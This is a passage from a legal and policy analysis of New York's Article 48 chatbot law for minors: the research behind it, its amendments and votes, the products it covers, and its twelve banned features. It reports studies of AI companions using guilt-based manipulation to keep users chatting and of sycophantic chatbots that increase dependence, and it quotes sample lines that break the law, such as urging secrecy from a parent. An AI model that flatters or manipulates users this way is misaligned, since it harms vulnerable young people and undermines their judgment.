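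The evidence that chatbots help teenagers comes from young people's own reports. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought a chatbot's advice when distressed called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND notes that these ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice. The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health asked more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 about their experiences. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common but didn't reliably last, and that neutral or bad experiences were more common among those who used AI as a substitute for care.

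Many of these young people had few alternatives. In The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*, 12% of the sample had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% of those users said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. In RAND's survey, 63% of those who had sought a chatbot's advice had told nobody about it. Supporters of the law can fairly see this secrecy as a warning sign, since no adult would know if the advice were bad. But making chatbots less appealing to these teenagers would not give them a trusted adult.

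### Experiments on the banned features

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to the law's rules on human persona. The researchers recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Every child read two conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In one, the chatbot writes like a friend: "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, it is also kind but says that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what students in general find helpful. The conversations were almost the same length, and the researchers randomized their order.

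The children more often preferred the friendlier chatbot, while their parents were more likely than they were to prefer the plainer one. The children's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Rating | Friend-like chatbot | Plainer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Seems human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

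Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful. Their averages don't fit that conclusion well, because the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, and they treat the trust gap as a real difference. Children may therefore find a plainer chatbot less helpful. The plainer style still scored 3.88 for helpfulness, which suggests that a chatbot can support a child without claiming to care about them.

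The children who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plainer one or liked both. This is the best evidence for the claim that a human persona appeals most to vulnerable children. But the children only read someone else's conversation about a fairly mild problem. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "I care" from that of praise or of a reminder that the chatbot has no feelings. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone became dependent.

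The evidence on emotional appeals comes from adults. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues, who had earlier found that companions reduce loneliness, examined 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave to goodbyes. About four in ten replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the character as physically holding them back. One wellness app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

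The researchers then tried these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 adults. The tactics increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by as much as 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and many came away with a worse opinion of the app. A few more minutes of chat is a modest harm for an adult. Because the experiment tested only adults, it doesn't show whether teenagers would find a guilt-inducing character harder to leave or would simply close the app.

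*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested flattery with adults too, in two experiments with 1,604 people. Some participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side, and others with one that didn't. Those whose chatbot sided with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and trusted it more. Teenagers quarrel with parents and friends at least as much as adults do, so a similar effect on them is plausible. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after one conversation, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

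None of these experiments compared chatbots with and without memory. The Meta study of 14 models found that a stored user profile makes chatbots somewhat more agreeable, but it used simulated users. Supporters of the ban on reusing personal details can therefore argue that memory increases flattery and that flattery affects adults' judgment. They have no experiment testing how a chatbot's memory affects young people.

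### How well the evidence fits the law

The table sorts these studies by the kind of feature that Article 48 bans.

| Kind of feature | Evidence from minors or simulated minors | Evidence from adults |
|---|---|---|
| Human persona | Experimental: more trust and closeness (Kim and colleagues); no measure of harm | Experimental, on companions as a whole: less loneliness |
| Emotional appeals | None on guilt or appeals to stay | Experimental: people stay longer after saying goodbye |
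| Flattery | Clark's tests, in which chatbots endorsed bad ideas; no effect on minors measured | Experimental: more certainty, less willingness to make up |
| Memory | None | None; only tests of the models themselves |
| Self-harm content | Tests with simulated teenagers, who received it; no measured effect on minors | None |

The correlations between chatbot use and poor mental health can't be tied to any one feature, because they come from surveys of how often young people use AI or whether they turn to it in distress. A chatbot used for comfort may combine a persona, memory and flattery. Even if researchers proved that heavy use makes teenagers lonelier, they would still have to find out which feature was responsible.

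The ban on encouraging self-harm doesn't need experimental evidence, and no ethics board would allow such an experiment. The bans on persona, flattery and memory need more support. The argument for the persona ban is that children trust a friend-like chatbot more, and that this trust then leads some of them into dependence or bad decisions. Kim and colleagues provide good evidence for the first claim. The evidence for the second comes mostly from the court cases and from correlations.

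Lawmakers may reasonably act before the research is settled. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a think tank, argued for this in AIBM (2025), a review of AI companions whose summary reads: "Evidence is weak, potential benefits are significant, yet risks are high." The institute wants companies to prove that companions are safe before offering them widely, partly because policymakers waited too long to act on social media. That argument is strongest for products that present themselves as a child's friend or lover, and weaker for memory in a general-purpose assistant, where there is the least evidence of harm to minors and where a student may just want the chatbot to remember which chemistry topics gave her trouble last week.

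## How the bill was written and changed, January to June 2026

Gonzalez's bill was one of two chatbot proposals that New York's leaders made in January 2026. Governor Hochul announced hers on January 5 at a high school in Erie County, as part of a package on children's online safety. WSHU's *Hochul seeks additional social media safeguards for kids* (2026) reported that she wanted to disable chatbots on social media platforms, while Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) referred to disabling "certain AI chatbot features for kids". Her budget memorandum, which the New York State Assembly posted, describes the proposal more exactly, as requiring online platforms to switch off integrated chatbots for child users while letting parents switch them back on.

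Gonzalez introduced S9051 in the Senate on January 27, and Alex Bores introduced the matching bill, A10379, in the Assembly on March 3. Their bill also covered standalone chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. It let minors keep using a chatbot as long as the company removed the forbidden features, and it gave parents no power to restore them.

In March the sponsors tried to get their bill passed as part of the state budget, as Article 47 had been. The New York State Senate's *NY Lawmakers and Common Sense Media Demand Passage of Online Protections* (2026) describes a March 10 lobbying day at which they asked for the budget to include both their bill and one by Senator Andrew Gounardes to limit contact between strangers and children on gaming platforms. The budget enacted in May left out their bill but included a version of Gounardes's, called the Safe by Design Act, which also "limits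 AI companions by default", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Proposal to Protect Kids Online Included in State Budget* (2026). The New York State Senate's *General Business Law* index lists the act as Article 45-B.

Hochul's proposal therefore became law, though perhaps in a narrower form, since her memorandum referred to integrated chatbots in general and the summary refers only to companions. Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed the new default but noted that it applied to "selected platforms", and urged legislators to pass the Gonzalez-Bores bill before the session ended.

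### The attorney general's part in the drafting

Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's announcement. Common Sense Media's fact sheet describes the bill as "written in partnership with" James. When the bill passed, the group said it had worked on the measure for more than a year and had been in contact with lawmakers and their staff almost daily.

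James's office would also have to carry out the law. From its first version, the bill relied on the age-checking rules her office was then writing for social media feeds, and it let her ban more chatbot features by regulation. An enforcer who helps draft a law can steer legislators away from unworkable rules, but she has little reason to limit her own discretion. The amendments that followed gave James more discretion.

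### The right to sue, and its removal

The first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), included a private right of action. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for actual damages, punitive damages (which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim), attorneys' fees and the profits the company made from the violation.

It also addressed causation, the hardest question in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. If a user harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, the court would presume that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. A family like Adam Raine's would have had to prove that the chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself, but not that the encouragement contributed to his death.

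On May 11 the sponsors removed the whole provision from both bills. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026) and the New York State Assembly's matching *A. 10379--B* (2026) leave enforcement to the attorney general alone, as does the final law. Families can still bring ordinary suits like the one the Raines filed, but Article 48 doesn't help them prove causation, and they can't enforce the statute themselves if the attorney general declines to act on a violation.

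### The three prints compared

The Assembly's print letters are one ahead of the Senate's. The New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--A* (2026) has the same operative text as the Senate's original bill, and the Assembly's *A10379 Summary* lists Assembly print C as identical to Senate print B, the version that passed. The table uses the Senate's letters.

| Point | Original (January 27) | Print A (May 11) | Print B (June 1) |
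|---|---|---|---|
| Product covered | "Advanced chatbot" | Same | "Covered AI companion" |
| Companies named | Developers and operators | Same | Operators |
| Customer service bots | Exempt | Exempt if they only answer prompts directly and can't discuss other topics | Exempt if they can't discuss other topics |
| Tools for efficiency, research or technical help | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if they can't discuss other topics |
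| Internal tools | Exempt for businesses and government agencies | Same | Exempt for businesses |
| Calling itself "I" or "me" | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Forbidden if put above the user's safety | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Personal opinions | Forbidden | Forbidden, "prompted or unprompted" | Same |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical nature | No separate item | Forbidden | Forbidden |
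| Promoting or facilitating serious physical harm to others | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not listed |
| Suits by injured people | Allowed | None | None |
| Age checks until the attorney general's rules take effect | No provision | No provision | Interim standards |
| Starting date | 180 days after becoming law | Same | January 1, 2027 |

The New York State Senate's final print defines a covered AI companion in the same words that had defined an advanced chatbot: a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The term includes AI companions as Article 47 describes them but isn't limited to them, so the law is broader than the new name in print B suggests.

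Removing developers from the bill also changed less than it seems to. The prohibition applied only to operators in every print. Developers mattered because they were among the "responsible parties" whom injured people could sue, and the bill no longer needed that term once print A had removed those suits. A less obvious edit in print B may matter more. The earlier prints defined an operator as anyone who "directly or indirectly" provides a chatbot, and print B drops those words. A company that only licenses its model for another company's companion app could have been an indirect provider under the earlier wording and probably isn't an operator now. The change doesn't help OpenAI with ChatGPT, because OpenAI provides it to users itself.

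Print A made the list of features stricter in some places and looser in others. In the original, most of the disputed items were examples of a single offence, simulating companionship. Print A made them separate prohibitions, twelve in all, lettered (a) to (l). It also cut the words tying flattery to safety. The original would probably have let a chatbot tell a student that her mediocre essay was superb, because that endangers nobody, but print A prohibited it. Print A also let the attorney general add any design feature that is "deceptive as to minors", a phrase it defined to include even "credulous and unthinking minors". It was more lenient on fictional characters. The original forbade a chatbot to suggest that it was a fictional character at all, whereas print A forbade this only if the character was human, alive or felt human emotions.

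Print B removed the item on physical harm to others, so Article 48 does not specifically ban helping a minor plan an attack. Eight other states later accused ChatGPT of helping people plan violence.

Because Print B set a fixed starting date, companies have about nine weeks to prepare after Hochul signed the bill on October 28. Under the original wording, they would have had six months, and the law would have taken effect on April 26, 2027.

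### The Business Council's objections

The Business Council of New York State, an employers' association, argued against the bill in a memo dated Saturday, May 9, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). The memo addressed the original Senate text and the matching Assembly print. The sponsors published their amendments on Monday, May 11, so they had probably settled the new wording before the memo appeared, though the council's lobbyists may well have made the same points to them earlier.

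The amendments met several of the council's complaints. The council had pointed out that the ban on pronouns would stop a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you", and print A dropped the ban. It had also said that private lawsuits would invite lawyers looking for settlements, and had asked that only the attorney general enforce the law. Print A made that change too. The council had objected to holding model developers and cloud providers liable for decisions they don't control, and print B removed developers from the bill.

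The council objected that the definition of "advanced chatbot" covered homework tutors, reading aids, coding assistants and voice assistants, which it argued did not pose the dangers of a companion chatbot. Print B's new exemption for research and technical tools may cover some of these, but only if they can't discuss anything else. The council also asked for an education exemption, noting that poorer students may use AI in place of a private tutor, but the sponsors did not add one.

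Most of its other objections went unanswered:

- New York should first see how Article 47 worked, since it had been in force for only six months.
- The ban on personal opinions would stop a tutor from writing "I think you did a great job on that answer". (After print A, that sentence might count as flattery too.)
- The twelve-hour limit on remembering personal details was arbitrary and would disrupt useful functions, such as accessibility features.
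- The bill defined a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, yet in practice required a check of every user's age.
- A company that broke a vague rule in good faith would have no chance to fix the problem before facing a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.
- A chatbot that disclosed that it was an AI at every interaction could still break the law.

"How can I help you today?" isn't a question about anyone's emotions, so the council's claim that the ban on unprompted emotional questions would catch it is weak. The council had a stronger example in "How are you feeling?", an obvious question for a mental health check-in tool to ask. It was also right that the ban on outputs that "optimize user engagement" at the expense of safety guardrails gives a company little idea of when helpfulness becomes an offence. That wording stayed in the bill through both rounds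 of amendment.

The council's broadest criticism was that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential technology. Under the text, minors could still use chatbots without the forbidden features, but a company that can't reliably remove flattery from its model might find it cheaper to turn minors away.

### The supporters' case

Supporters wanted the broad coverage that the council objected to. Common Sense Media argues in its fact sheet that children start using a chatbot for schoolwork and later bring it personal problems, by which time they are more likely to take its replies as advice from a trusted friend. If so, an exemption for any product that helps with homework would exclude the chatbots to which children become attached. The argument fits what is known of Adam Raine, who used a general-purpose assistant, but the fact sheet cites no study showing how often children make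 this shift. The argument is also a weaker reason for covering a reading app that can discuss only reading.

Gonzalez mainly argued that the bill was urgent, saying in January that the longer the state waited, the more children were "left vulnerable to exploitation". At the March event, Nathan Thoma, a psychologist at Weill Cornell Medical College, said that social media companies had hacked people's attention and that the makers of companion-like chatbots were now "hacking the human attachment system". Other supporters were less hostile to the technology. When Gonzalez introduced the bill, the New York conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, said that chatbots could be "powerful learning supports" for students, and backed the bill as a way to keep those benefits while setting boundaries.

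The fact sheet is an unreliable guide to the bill's text. It gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, the figure in the SAFE for Kids Act, but every print of the bill sets a maximum of $25,000. It also lists "unsupervised therapy" among the forbidden features, a phrase that news reports repeated but that appears in no print. The nearest provisions ban implying a professional relationship with the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and reusing information about the user's health.

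### The votes

No legislator is recorded as voting against the bill at any stage. The committee votes were 7 to 0 in Internet and Technology, which Gonzalez chairs, on February 25, and 20 to 0 in Finance on April 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026). The bill had bipartisan support. By June, Gonzalez had 13 co-sponsors in the Senate, including the Republicans Jack Martins, Anthony Palumbo and Bill Weber, and Bores had 36 in the Assembly.

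Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reported that the Senate passed print B unanimously on Thursday, June 4, and that the Assembly voted the next day, shortly before the legislature adjourned. Bloomberg Government described the Assembly's vote as unanimous too. TechTimes' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, citing the Transparency Coalition, gives the totals as 60 to 0 in the Senate and 137 to 0 in the Assembly. Dropping the private right of action may have softened opposition outside the chamber, but the bill probably didn't need the concession to pass, since both Senate committees had approved it without dissent when it still included the right to sue.

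Bores, who was then running for Congress, said on the day of the Assembly vote that the bill had faced significant opposition from technology and business groups. Its supporters expected those groups to turn to the governor, who can ask for chapter amendments when she signs. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called on Hochul that day to sign the bill "as passed". The group said that more than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York had endorsed it. Hochul did not commit to this, and her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that the governor would review the legislation. Devoe added that Hochul had first proposed guardrails on chatbots in 2025.

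## Which chatbots the law covers

Article 48 covers far more than companion chatbots, although its heading includes "AI companion" and the Associated Press reported it as a set of limits on those chatbots. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) depends on how a product works, not on its purpose or how a company advertises it. Purpose matters only for the exemptions, and a general-purpose assistant doesn't meet their conditions.

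### The definition, element by element

A covered AI companion is a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A product must normally have all of these traits.

The bill describes generative AI as models that imitate the patterns in their input data to produce new text, images, audio or video. This definition covers language models but not older help bots that look for keywords and return prewritten answers, because those bots don't generate new text.

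A natural language interface lets people use ordinary words, in writing or sound, which includes voice assistants and talking toys. A photo app that runs a generative model when the user presses a button has no such interface.

The bill doesn't define "ongoing, adaptive responses". Read plainly, the phrase means that the system keeps replying as the conversation continues, and that each reply depends on what the user has written. Any ordinary chat with a language model fits. A tool that returns one picture for one request and allows no follow-up gives an adaptive response, but hardly an ongoing one.

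The bill exempts customer service bots that can discuss nothing else, which makes it hard for a company to argue that "ongoing" means a relationship lasting weeks or months. Few people have lasting relationships with such bots, so the legislature would have had little reason to exempt them if the definition covered only lasting relationships.

Under the last part of the definition, the term "includes but is not limited to" an AI companion as Article 47 describes one. Article 47 defines an AI companion in paragraphs (a) and (b) and lists the exclusions in paragraph (c) (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). Article 48 refers only to (a) and (b), so a company can't rely on the older exclusion for tools "primarily designed and marketed" for research. The omission looks deliberate, because another New York statute, on online platforms, adopts Article 47's whole definition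 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*).

The law borrows its definition of an AI companion from Article 47, which covers any kind of AI, generative or not. A robot that only chooses from recorded lines could therefore be covered if it remembers a child, asks how she feels and keeps up a conversation about her life. There are probably few such products.

### Why the definition covers ChatGPT

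ChatGPT meets the new definition in Article 48 because it composes its replies with a language model, takes typed or spoken questions, and adjusts each reply to the conversation so far. Gemini and Claude meet it for the same reasons. Under Article 47, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, or that it marketed the product for research and work, but neither argument matters under the new definition. Article 47 also protects only people who use a companion "for personal use". Article 48 leaves out that limit, so it covers a conversation about an essay as well as one about a break-up.

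The law's definition expressly goes beyond AI companions. A company could still argue that the law shouldn't cover a tool such as a spreadsheet helper, because the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* gives the aim as protecting children from "AI companion chatbots". But courts normally follow a statute's own definition over the everyday meaning of a word. Markus Brinsa, a consultant, likewise points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that a company doesn't have to design or market its product as a friend for the law to apply.

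A definition based on marketing would also be hard to apply to products that serve several purposes. Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*, a law firm's guide to the earlier New York and California laws, notes that Meta AI offers chatbots designed to act as assistants, friends or romantic partners.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares state laws, including Article 47 but not Article 48. Most of these laws are narrower than Article 48 and cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Article 48 is at least as broad as those five laws, since a system that answers in a flat, mechanical style can still give ongoing, adaptive responses.

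### The three exemptions

The prohibition doesn't apply to a chatbot that a company makes available "solely" for one of these purposes:

- customer service, or information about a business's products, services and customer accounts, if the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose";
- efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, on the same condition;
- internal purposes or employee productivity, for a system that a business uses.

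"Solely" means that a second purpose defeats the exemption. A bank's help bot would lose the exemption if the bank added a mode for chatting with its cartoon mascot. The condition about other topics is stricter because it concerns what the chatbot can do as well as what the company intends. The law firm Fox Rothschild omits this condition from its summary of the exemptions, which could lead the maker of a coding assistant to think its product was exempt.

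The exemption's reach depends on how strictly "unable" is read. Companies usually keep a chatbot on its subject with a system prompt, and sometimes with a filter that blocks messages on other subjects. Neither is perfect, and a persistent user can often persuade a language model to go off topic. If "unable" means that no user could ever get an off-topic answer, almost no chatbot built on a general model qualifies, and the exemption is nearly worthless. A court would probably accept a chatbot that reliably refuses off-topic requests in ordinary use, but it isn't clear how many lapses the court would tolerate. The attorney general could usefully settle this by regulation.

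Read strictly, the condition could also discourage a basic safety measure. If a girl tells a shoe shop's help bot that she wants to die and it replies with a crisis line number, the bot has responded on a topic outside customer service. Holding that reply against the shop would be perverse, and a court would probably find a way not to, but the bill doesn't mention the problem.

The same condition is hard to apply to the research exemption, because research can be about anything. A legal database that answers only questions of law clearly meets it. The maker of an AI search tool might claim that every factual answer, on any subject, stays within the purpose of research. That argument is weaker if the tool also advises a teenager on whether her boyfriend is lying to her.

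The exemption for businesses' internal systems doesn't limit the topics a chatbot can discuss. A 17-year-old intern at an accounting firm could therefore use the firm's general assistant, with all its usual features, as long as the firm provides it only for work. Government offices lost this exemption when print B of the bill replaced print A.

An exempt chatbot is not subject to any part of the prohibition, including the age check and the provisions on suicide and sexual content. The legislature therefore had a good reason to keep the exemptions narrow.

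### Eight products

Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), published two days after the signing, found no regulation or ruling that applied the definition to a particular product. The answers below are therefore based on the wording of print B, which later amendments could change.

| Product | Does the law cover it? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Clear |
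| A character app | Yes, and Article 47 probably does too | Clear |
| A shop's help bot | Not if it can discuss only the shop's business | Depends on the meaning of "unable" |
| A homework tutor that will discuss anything | Yes | Clear |
| A coding assistant for the public | Yes, unless it can discuss only technical matters | Clear for one that chats about other things |
| A talking toy | Yes, if a generative model composes its speech | Fairly clear |
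| A game character | Yes, if a generative model composes its dialogue | Fairly clear for long conversations, arguable for single lines |
| A school's licensed system | Probably, when students use it | Arguable, especially as to who the operator is |

The law might still cover the homework tutor if it taught only algebra. The nearest exemption is for "research or technical assistance", and teaching a 14-year-old to factor a quadratic isn't clearly either one. Its maker could argue that the tutor qualifies as "efficiency improvements", but that phrase doesn't seem to fit teaching.

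A coding assistant gives technical assistance, so whether the law covers it depends on whether it can also talk about other things. An assistant built on a general model usually can, unless the company blocks it. Coverage may also differ between users of the same product. The internal-use exemption applies to a programmer whose employer supplies the assistant for work, but not to a 16-year-old who uses it at home to build a game.

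Limiting what a toy or game character can talk about doesn't exempt it from the law, because entertainment isn't an exempt purpose. A pirate in a video game who can discuss only his treasure map is still a covered AI companion if a language model generates his replies. California's earlier companion law, SB 243, does exempt limited video game bots and stand-alone voice devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Tobey and colleagues found exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions, such as a limited game feature, in every law they compared except Hawaii's. New York's legislators may have meant to include toys, which very young children use, but the benefit of covering such limited game characters is harder to see.

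Schools are the most difficult case. Students aren't employees, and a public school district isn't a business entity in any ordinary sense, so the internal-use exemption probably doesn't apply. The Business Council's claim that a district deploying an AI reading assistant would itself be subject to the prohibitions is doubtful. The bill's definition of "person" lists individuals, partnerships, corporations and associations and ends with "any other form of business enterprise", which suggests that the legislature had private organizations in mind. A district could reasonably argue that it isn't an operator. The software company supplying the system probably is one, if students log in to a service that the company runs.

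### The operator behind a borrowed model

Many companies that offer chatbots haven't built a language model. Suppose a sportswear brand licenses one from OpenAI and uses it to run "Coach", a chatbot that gives teenagers training advice and will discuss whatever else they bring up. The brand provides Coach to its users, so it is the operator. Brinsa warns such companies not to assume that compliance is only their vendor's problem. OpenAI probably isn't an operator of Coach, because it supplies the model to the brand and print B no longer includes those who provide a chatbot "indirectly".

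This puts the duty on the company with less control over how the model behaves. The brand can write the system prompt, add filters and decide what Coach remembers, but it usually can't retrain a model that tends to flatter. But it can choose a different model or keep minors out, and it decided to offer Coach to teenagers.

The answer is less certain if a vendor runs the entire service and the brand contributes only its name and a place on its website. Both could be said to provide the chatbot, and the definition does not limit a product to one operator. A teenager who downloads an open model and runs it on her own computer provides the chatbot to herself, and the definition of a covered user excludes anyone acting as an operator.

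The definition of an operator also mentions affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, which makes it harder to avoid the law by moving a chatbot into a small subsidiary. But its closing words, "who provides a covered AI companion to a user", could describe either the subsidiary or the owner, so a parent company might be an operator automatically or only if it provides the chatbot itself. The bill separately defines a "responsible party", which includes any individual who controls an operator's compliance, but no other provision uses the term.

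### Users physically in New York

The law applies to conduct that occurs at least partly in New York, and it treats a conversation as wholly outside the state if the user is physically outside. It doesn't matter where the user lives or where the company is based. The law protects a girl from New Jersey while she is on a school trip to Manhattan, but not a boy from Buffalo while he is on holiday in Toronto. Character.AI must comply for users in New York even though it is based in California, and a startup in Brooklyn doesn't have to follow Article 48 when it serves users in Ohio.

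Companies estimate a user's location from the device's internet address, and the estimate can be wrong near a state border. People can also disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another place. The bill has no exception for a company that makes an honest mistake about location. The term "actual knowledge" appears in the definition of a covered minor, where it concerns the user's age, but not in the definition of a covered user, which depends on being in New York. A cautious company might apply the New York rules in neighboring states too, or nationwide.

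### The dispute over tutors and general assistants

Opponents say the definition covers tools that have little to do with companionship. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has warned that companies might restrict tutoring, homework and coding tools. The Business Council cited a nonprofit that uses AI to teach languages to poorer communities, and a university that lets high school students use its research assistant. The research exemption added in June may protect the university, but a language tutor still has no obvious exemption.

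In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that state chatbot laws in general should be narrow, protecting children from documented harms without cutting them off from useful tools. She counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and worries that companies will have to follow a patchwork of rules while children remain poorly protected.

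Supporters reply that some of the documented harms are attributed to general assistants, as in the lawsuits over ChatGPT. Common Sense Media adds that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than AI companions. A law limited to companions would then not cover the products that most teenagers use, including ChatGPT, the chatbot in the Raine case.

In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. The objection may still be right, but the companies' involvement is a reason to be careful with exemptions that depend on a product's stated purpose. Pew found that teenagers use chatbots mostly to find information and do schoolwork, so a broad exemption for educational tools could exclude ChatGPT from the law.

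The supporters have the stronger argument about general assistants and homework tutors that will discuss anything, because a child can confide in them. That argument doesn't apply to a tutor that can discuss only algebra or a pirate character that can discuss only his treasure map. The legislature could exempt any chatbot that reliably keeps to a narrow subject, such as refunds, and the law would still cover ChatGPT.

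## The twelve features banned for minors

An operator whose chatbot falls under Article 48 may not give minors any of twelve features. Section 1800(8) of print B, as the New York State Senate published it, lists them as items (a) to (l). A feature is unsafe if it matches any one item, and no item requires the attorney general to prove that a child was harmed or that the company intended harm. Items (a) to (g) concern how a chatbot presents itself, how it treats the user and what it remembers. Item (h) lets the attorney general add features by regulation. Items (i) to (l) concern dangerous advice, secrecy, engagement and sexual content.

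The table applies every item except (h) to sample replies. The doubtful reply under (d) is the Future of Privacy Forum's example, and the one under (e) is adapted from Brinsa. A reply allowed under one item may still be banned under another.

| Item | Plainly breaks it | Plainly doesn't | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Seeming human, alive or emotional | "I'm a girl in your grade, and I've missed you." | "I'm an AI, so I've never tasted pizza." | "I'd be happy to help." |
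| (b) Relationship or authority | "I'm your boyfriend." | "A school counselor could help with that." | "I'm your math tutor." |
| (c) Opinions and emotional appeals | "Please don't go. I'll be lonely." | "Some critics found the film too long." | "I think the answer is 12." |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the smartest person alive." | "That's correct." | "I'm proud of you for telling me that." |
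| (e) Unprompted talk about feelings | "The capital is Lima. Have you been lonely lately?" | "Losing a dog is painful", to a girl who says she is sad about her dog | "This assignment is frustrating", to a student who hasn't said so |
| (f) Old personal information | "Did you make up with your dad after last week's fight?" | "The last lesson covered the causes of the French Revolution." | "Fractions gave you trouble last week, so start with these." |
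| (g) Deception about being a machine | "A real person types these replies." | "A computer program writes these replies." | "Experts disagree about whether I'm conscious." |
| (i) Self-harm, eating disorders, drugs | Tips for hiding an eating disorder | "You can call or text 988 right now." | "If you drink at the party, don't drive home." |
| (j) Secrecy and isolation | "Keep our chats secret from your mom." | "Tell your mom what happened." | "That scrape doesn't need a doctor." |
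| (k) Engagement above safety | "Ignore that break reminder. Stay and I'll tell you a secret." | "Here's another practice problem." | "Time for a break! Or do you want to know who stole the map?" |
| (l) Sexual content | A graphic sex scene | An explanation of how pregnancy begins | Instructions for using a condom |

### Posing as human or having feelings

Item (a) covers outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character, real or fictional, who "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". Polite phrases such as "I'd be happy to help" and "I'm sorry to hear that" could fall under this item because, read literally, they suggest that the chatbot has emotions. A court could treat them as set phrases that nobody takes literally, but a cautious company can avoid the problem by having its chatbot just answer the question.

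Role-play is a bigger problem. If a history teacher has her class interview Abraham Lincoln through a chatbot, the interview probably breaks the rule. The company could argue that the chatbot doesn't "suggest" it is Lincoln, since no student believes it is. But the item also covers fictional characters, and hardly anyone believes a chatbot really is one, so that part of the ban would prohibit almost nothing unless pretending counts.

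The ban doesn't cover a robot character that isn't alive and shows no feelings. It also doesn't cover a story about Lincoln, because the chatbot is writing about him rather than as him. The ban would end most interactive fiction in which a child talks to a human character. But CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology firms that asked Hochul to veto the bill, overstated the effect when it warned that it would "effectively eliminate" creative writing among other uses.

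Item (g) bans features that are "deceptive as to minors concerning the mechanical and non-sentient nature" of the chatbot. An output only needs a "capacity or tendency" to deceive, so the attorney general doesn't have to identify a child who was fooled. The test also includes gullible minors. A synthetic voice that pauses as if to breathe might qualify. It is less clear whether the three moving dots that suggest someone is typing would, because they are part of the app's screen rather than a reply, and the bill doesn't define "outputs".

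### What a chatbot may say about being conscious

Children ask chatbots whether they are conscious. The bill treats the chatbot's "non-sentient nature" as a fact. A chatbot that answers "Yes, and I get lonely when you leave" breaks items (a) and (g), but it can answer "No, I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings" without breaking either item.

A chatbot might instead reply that experts disagree about whether systems like it are conscious. The company could defend this reply as accurate, but it could still mislead a trusting ten-year-old about the chatbot's nature as the statute describes it. The attorney general could rely on the statute's wording instead of proving that the chatbot isn't conscious. Even the denial "I don't think I'm conscious," which agrees with the statute, sounds like a personal opinion, which item (c) forbids.

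The safest approach is for the chatbot to deny having feelings and discuss the philosophy only in general terms: "I'm a computer program without human feelings. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could be conscious." A 17-year-old writing an essay on the subject would still get a useful answer. A company whose chatbot tells adults that the question is open would need a different reply for minors. Article 47 doesn't create this difficulty, because its notice only has to say that the user isn't communicating with a human.

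### Claiming a relationship or authority

Item (b) forbids "stating or implying" that the chatbot has a "personal relationship, professional relationship, or an authority figure role with the user". The bill's original print gave "romantic partner, friend, family member, coach or counselor" as examples. Print A dropped the examples and added the authority figure role.

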